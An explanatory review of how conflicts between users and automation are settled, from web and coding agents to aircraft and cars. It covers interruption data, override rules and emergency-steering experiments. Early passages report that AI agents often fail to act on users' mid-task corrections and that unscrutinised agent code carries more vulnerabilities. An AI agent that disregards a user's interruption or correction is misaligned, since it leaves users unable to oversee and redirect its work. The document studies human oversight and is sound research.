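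Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, operate pages the agent couldn't, and enforce their preferences. Some of these preferences emerged only during the task. For example, people who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw the agent choose the wrong one. The agent had followed its instructions, so interpreting the original request more accurately would not have prevented the conflict.

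Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they shared control. One group rarely stepped in, another made brief corrections and handed control back, and a third alternated with the agent throughout. The fourth group also stepped in rarely, but they did so late and tended to finish the task themselves. A simple count of interventions would make the fourth group look satisfied when they may have given up on the agent. The researchers fixed the number of groups at four, and 20 participants are too few to show how common each style is.

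Researchers trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at that point instead of carrying on. In a user study, people rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Asking at the right moment gives users a say before the agent acts, but the usefulness ratings don't show whether the agents asked about the decisions that mattered most.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record of disagreement, with almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%, so most objections came after it had finished a piece of work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

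Pushback included corrections, rejections and reports of failures, so it covered malfunctions as well as conflicts over goals. The researchers compared several language models with human experts, then used one to classify the messages. Correcting an agent was routine for these developers, but they had all chosen to log their sessions publicly, and other people may do it more or less often.

These developers kept a strong influence because they decided which code to save to the project. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote was saved. The agents rewrote the rest, or the developers changed or discarded it. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the saved code, the share rose to 65.0%, which Baumann and colleagues note could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automatic checker found that code from these sessions introduced almost four times as many security vulnerabilities per line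 as code that people wrote themselves. This fits less scrutiny, although the kinds of work may also have differed.

Users can also give up the chance to object before an agent acts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, including Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and people granted more autonomy as they gained experience. They may have had good reason to trust the agent, but with automatic approval they can object only by interrupting it or undoing its work.

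An interruption restores the user's influence only if the agent acts on it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using simulated users and 165 web tasks. Partway through each task, a message added a requirement, corrected an error in the request or withdrew a condition. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks after an added requirement, and the other five completed between 23% and 44%. When the original request contained an error, most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so their successes after receiving it show that they used it.

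Claude Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and current agents may do better. Some of the failures may also have been due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption. But the test was easy in one important respect, since the new message never invalidated the agent's earlier work. Real users often object because the agent has just done something wrong. If it has already sent an email to the wrong person, the user's correction comes too late to affect that email, even if the agent follows it perfectly.

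## Whether the human or the automation should prevail

The user of a web agent can often object after seeing what it does, but when a driver and a car steer differently to avoid a pedestrian, there may be only a second to resolve the conflict. Designers therefore have to settle such conflicts in advance with an arbitration rule, which either combines the person's command with the automation's or selects one of them. The rule has to work without reliable information about which command is right, because a system that could reliably detect its own mistakes would seldom need an override.

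### The case for human authority

One answer is human-centred automation, the principle that a person always keeps final authority over the automation, including over who does which task. Its supporters include Charles Billings, who warned that adaptive automation threatened pilots' authority. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* turns the principle into a design rule, "Defer to People", which says that users must always be able to take full control because people remain responsible for the outcome even while the automation is acting.

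But responsibility is partly a matter of choice, since a law could make the manufacturer responsible whenever the automation is driving. In practice, people tend to blame the driver. De Winter and colleagues report that respondents in a 2022 study did so even when a crash followed a sudden automation failure. The argument therefore works best as a conditional claim that anyone who holds a person responsible for an outcome should also give them the means to change it.

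People can also respond to things designers didn't foresee, such as a hole in the road, and can sometimes tell that a sensor is wrong. The pilots of the 737 MAX needed a lasting override because a false reading kept setting off the automation.

The heuristics require that people have the time and ability to monitor the automation and step in, in addition to a formal right to intervene. Inagaki also points out that giving authority to a computer that can fail may force operators to watch it constantly, on top of their original work.

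The heuristics draw on a review of 120 articles, and 21 practitioners helped refine them by using them to evaluate designs. These trials tested whether designers could apply the heuristics, not whether deferring to people makes a system safer.

### When there is no time to decide

Inagaki describes authority with a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. In Inagaki's reading, the person keeps final authority only up to level 5.

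One system at level 6 prevents combat aircraft from flying into the ground. When it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft clear.

Automation can also act without permission and still serve the user's goal. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They immediately applied full thrust to climb, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended while descending. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have prevented the crash by retracting them, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

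Inagaki's most developed example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge the situation, decide, and begin to slow down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

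Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides. As a simplified illustration, suppose that one alert in ten is false and that the computer aborts on every alert below V1. The pilot recognises every false alert, but in one alert in ten hesitates over a real failure and brakes too late.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless abort | 5 | 20 |
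| Cost of braking late | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

The pilot should decide at low speed, when a short delay does little harm, and the computer should decide just below V1. But if a more decisive pilot braked late in only 1% of alerts, the expected loss just below V1 would fall to 1, and the pilot should keep authority there too.

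Inagaki's full model has the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the plane's speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the speed is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances.

One alternative to this transfer of authority is a better display. The alert "Engine failure" means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, so pilots have to interpret it. According to Inagaki's analysis, pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display showed them directly whether to go or abort. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested such improvements in 1999, people still decided less accurately than when authority moved between human and computer.

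This is a strong argument against giving people the final decision in every case. It applies most clearly when the person and the computer share a goal and differ mainly in speed. A pilot who could see a vehicle blocking the runway might have good reason to reject the standard decision, and leaving such reasons out of a model would understate the value of the pilot's authority.

Experiments on whether people or the system should turn on automation have had mixed results. Inagaki cites one in which people managed resources more efficiently when they made the choice themselves. In others, human control worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and tired people often failed to turn on automation they were supposed to use. In a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency, level 6 automation completed the procedure fastest, but level 7 produced the least mental workload. The best level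 for the same task and simulated operators therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to improve speed or reduce mental workload.

### The argument over cars

Three researchers debated shared and traded control in lectures for about ten years before writing a 2022 paper in which each argues a separate position.

David Abbink favours haptic shared control as long as drivers are responsible for correcting the automation. In his view, people who only supervise a car lose track of what is happening, rely on it too much and get out of practice. Drivers who share the steering can feel what the automation is doing and correct it without switching it off. They can also use the fast reflexes people rely on when walking or cycling. Abbink accepts that traded control is the best choice once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the car while the automation is active.

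Joost de Winter replies that sharing control preserves the human errors that automation could remove. The gains in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, haptic guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the middle of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. The drivers also went faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7, which may have offset some of the safety benefit.

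De Winter also thinks that conflicts are inevitable, because no model will always predict what the driver wants. The forces can confuse drivers even without a conflict. A driver who follows the automation's path closely may feel almost no force, and so be unable to tell whether the system is on.

Automatic emergency braking seems to support de Winter, since regulators require it even though it can act without the driver. Abbink wants to leave it out of the comparison because it acts only when a crash is imminent, for example less than 0.8 seconds away. De Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample to save his argument. That objection is fair against the general claim for shared control. But Abbink's distinction still matters for deciding who should have authority, because a driver can do very little in the last 0.8 seconds and much more in the ten seconds before that.

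Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, argues that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, a car can usually alert the driver early enough for a safe takeover, so traded control works well. On a more complex road, the automation may fail without warning, and a driver who is already steering, as in shared control, can correct the failure sooner. In the busiest city traffic, he expects that drivers will have to switch off even shared control.

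This is the most convincing of the three positions, although Petermeijer presents it as a hypothesis and his illustrative curves are not measured data. He also expects traded control to become suitable for more roads as the technology improves. Complexity seems to matter because it affects both how often the automation is wrong and how long the driver has to correct the error.

### Emergency steering with one second to spare

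The debate draws on an experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), reported in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*. Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulated car at 60 km/h. Sometimes a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the road from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about one second ahead of the car. The automation then steered left to avoid it.

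The drivers formed three groups of 16. In one group, the automation had full control during the manoeuvre. These drivers could feel and move the steering wheel, but their movements had no effect on the car. In the other two groups, the wheel stayed connected and the automation guided it either weakly or strongly. The strong guidance was about three times as stiff as the weak guidance.

Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled as intended, and then one fault. For half of each group, the fault was that the automation stayed idle when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, the automation was adversarial and steered into oncoming traffic when the lane was clear.

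| Automation's behaviour | Crashes, full automation | Crashes, strong guidance | Crashes, weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Idle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Adversarial | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was correct, every difference between the groups was statistically significant. When it was adversarial, drivers with weak guidance crashed significantly less often than the others. When the automation was idle, the differences could easily be due to chance.

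Some drivers with strong guidance said they had recognised the adversarial fault but could not overpower the automation in time. Even when it was correct, strong guidance caused a few cars to swing beyond the edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that their drivers first fought the steering and then let go when they saw the obstacle.

De Winter uses these results to estimate the number of crashes in 1,000 emergencies if the automation is correct 99% of the time and adversarial 1% of the time. For weak guidance, the calculation is:

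990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 228

The same method gives 55 crashes for strong guidance and 10 for full automation. The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates.

| Share of interventions that are adversarial | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 10% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 25% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 40% | 400 | 378 | 286 |

Full automation has the fewest crashes until about 27% of interventions are adversarial, and weak guidance has the fewest above that. De Winter correctly says that full automation would still be ahead at 25%, but the lead is too small to mean much. If one more of the eight drivers with strong guidance had avoided the oncoming traffic, strong guidance would have had fewer crashes than full automation at that rate.

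An error rate of 27% is a share of interventions, and real emergencies are rare, so even a car that seldom errs could reach it. The adversarial fault happened during ordinary driving, so the number of such faults depends on how far people drive, whereas in de Winter's estimate it depends on the number of emergencies. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres and swerves for no reason once every 200,000. Its owner would find it very reliable, yet a third of its interventions would be false, and weak guidance would lead to the fewest crashes.

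The type of error matters too. If a quarter of the interventions were idle instead of adversarial, the method would give 188 crashes for full automation, 160 for strong guidance and 232 for weak. The gap between strong and weak guidance is doubtful here, because an idle motor doesn't push at all. Chance or the drivers' expectations may explain it. Several drivers in the full-automation group said they had relied on the system and reacted late or not at all.

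The estimate also assumes that people would behave on the road as they did in the simulator. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation would always help them, and it did so eight times in a row. This probably made drivers slower to resist the fault. It may also have made them more willing to accept correct interventions than someone startled by a first intervention after years of driving. If drivers on the road spoiled correct interventions twice as often, the estimate at a 1% error rate would rise from 55 to 102 for strong guidance and from 228 to 452 for weak guidance. It would stay at 10 for full automation, because drivers can't interfere with it.

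Counting crashes also treats them all as equally serious. People may find it harder to accept a crash the automation caused by swerving needlessly into oncoming traffic than one it failed to prevent. De Winter and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that the public will tolerate self-driving cars only if they are considerably safer than human drivers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose automation that holds the wheel more firmly when it is more confident. This would help when the software is unsure but, as with confidence-based blending in robot arms, the user would have the least control when the software is confident but wrong.

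### Errors that leave more time

An earlier experiment gave drivers and automation longer to react. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked 11 people to drive a simulated vehicle at 10 metres per second, with obstacles appearing about four seconds ahead. In each run of ten obstacles, two were invisible to the driver and the automation failed to detect another two. The driver or the automation alone would therefore hit 20% of the obstacles.

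| Who could take control | Obstacles hit, all | Obstacles hit, invisible to the driver | Obstacles hit, undetected by the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and automation shared the steering | 6 of 330 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Driver took over by pressing a button | 10 of 330 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Automation took over when it predicted a crash | 22 of 330 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The overall difference between the three designs was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that sharing is best. But when the driver couldn't see the obstacle, the design in which the automation took over failed significantly more often than the other two. These drivers kept their hands on the wheel, and some may have resisted a swerve that seemed pointless to them. The automation in this design also stepped in only once it predicted a crash, which may have left it less room to swerve.

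Abbink's most striking evidence is a 2008 study by Flemisch and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues describe. The automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while all those who had left it to the automation drove off the road. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at such a moment is rare. That limits how many crashes shared control would prevent, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that drivers recover better if they are already steering. The study is less relevant to the question of authority, because automation that has stopped steering doesn't resist the driver.

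Petermeijer's own experiment, published in 2022, did involve a disagreement. On a test track, the automation drove a real car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could move further away and keep the automation on, but they felt it pushing back. The drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer thinks both experiences could annoy people enough that they stop using the system.

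George and colleagues compared shared and traded control in the 2026 simulator study in which the automation steered towards a motorcycle. With traded control, any torque above 0.2 Nm from the driver reduced the automation's authority to zero. Drivers using shared control responded an average of 1.33 standard deviations sooner and used less peak force. The researchers detected the response differently in the two modes, so part of the difference in timing may come from the measurement. But drivers using shared control also kept a longer time to collision with the motorcycle, which the researchers calculated the same way in both modes.

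These results favour shared control when the driver is right and has time to act. They don't show that it is better than every form of traded control, because George and colleagues deliberately used a simple version without warnings or requests to take over.

The study also complicates the argument from responsibility. The researchers had told drivers to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely, and drivers felt about equally responsible in both modes. They also felt more in control in runs where they reacted later, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People can evidently feel responsible and in control without having the best chance of preventing a crash.

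### How hard an override should be

Designers can let the user override the automation instantly, make overriding it require deliberate effort, or set a limit the user can't cross. Each rule protects against one kind of mistake but exposes the user to another.

| Rule | Example | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute override | A light turn of the wheel returns the steering to the driver | False or unwanted interventions | A startled or accidental movement cancels a correct intervention |
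| Override by deliberate effort | The driver has to overpower strong guidance | Accidental inputs and brief panic | The user recognises an error but can't stop it in time |
| Limit the user can't cross | The car ignores the steering wheel during an emergency manoeuvre | Human error during the manoeuvre | The user can't stop a false intervention |

An absolute override also has to last long enough to be useful. In the traded control that George and colleagues tested, the automation began to take the steering back once the driver's torque had stayed below the limit for a second. A driver could easily stop an action but would soon have to do so again if the automation still had the wrong path. Several participants said having to readjust after abrupt takeovers reduced their sense of control.

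Airbus treated a force of 15 kilograms on the control column as the sign that a pilot wanted to disconnect the autopilot. But drivers and pilots differ in strength, and a startled person may push as hard as a determined one. A guarded button or a second press can also show that the user is acting deliberately, without requiring strength. Both take time, so they suit a car that is drifting towards the wrong lane better than one that is about to hit something.

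FHWA (2015), a research digest from the US highway agency, describes a compromise for avoiding pedestrians, vehicles and objects, in which the driver decides whether to act and the automation controls how the car steers. If the driver brakes without steering, the system treats this as a decision to avoid the obstacle and turns the wheel itself. This reduces the conflict with human authority, provided that the driver wanted to steer around the obstacle. But a driver who had decided to stop in a straight line would also brake without turning the wheel.

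A limit that users can't cross is easiest to defend when the system can recognise the danger reliably, the person has no time left to act, and a mistaken action would do little harm. Petermeijer defends automatic emergency braking on similar grounds, arguing that it is relatively easy to establish that a crash is imminent and that hard braking is the best response, and that failing to brake in a real emergency guarantees a bad outcome. Emergency steering is harder to justify because a false swerve can itself cause a serious crash. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested it in two simulator studies and one on a test track. They concluded that it could improve safety, but also discussed whether drivers can cope with a false activation and override it.

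The rule that people must always be able to take full control is therefore too strict for the last second before a crash. In the emergency-steering experiment, drivers with weak guidance hit 29 obstacles that the automation would otherwise have avoided. But the heuristics also include using the least assertive technology that will work, on a scale from displaying information to recommending, interrupting and finally taking control. This is a sensible way to keep exceptions to the rule narrow. For example, a car that is allowed to steer against its driver for one second to avoid a pedestrian needn't be allowed to do so when it changes lanes.

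Designers can also limit the automation instead of the user. Boeing did this when it redesigned the 737 MAX so that pilots could always counteract its automatic trim with the control column. Such a limit lets the automation act quickly and the user correct its mistakes, but it works only if the automation can do its job within it. Emergency steering often can't, because a swerve gentle enough for any driver to override may be too gentle to avoid a pedestrian.
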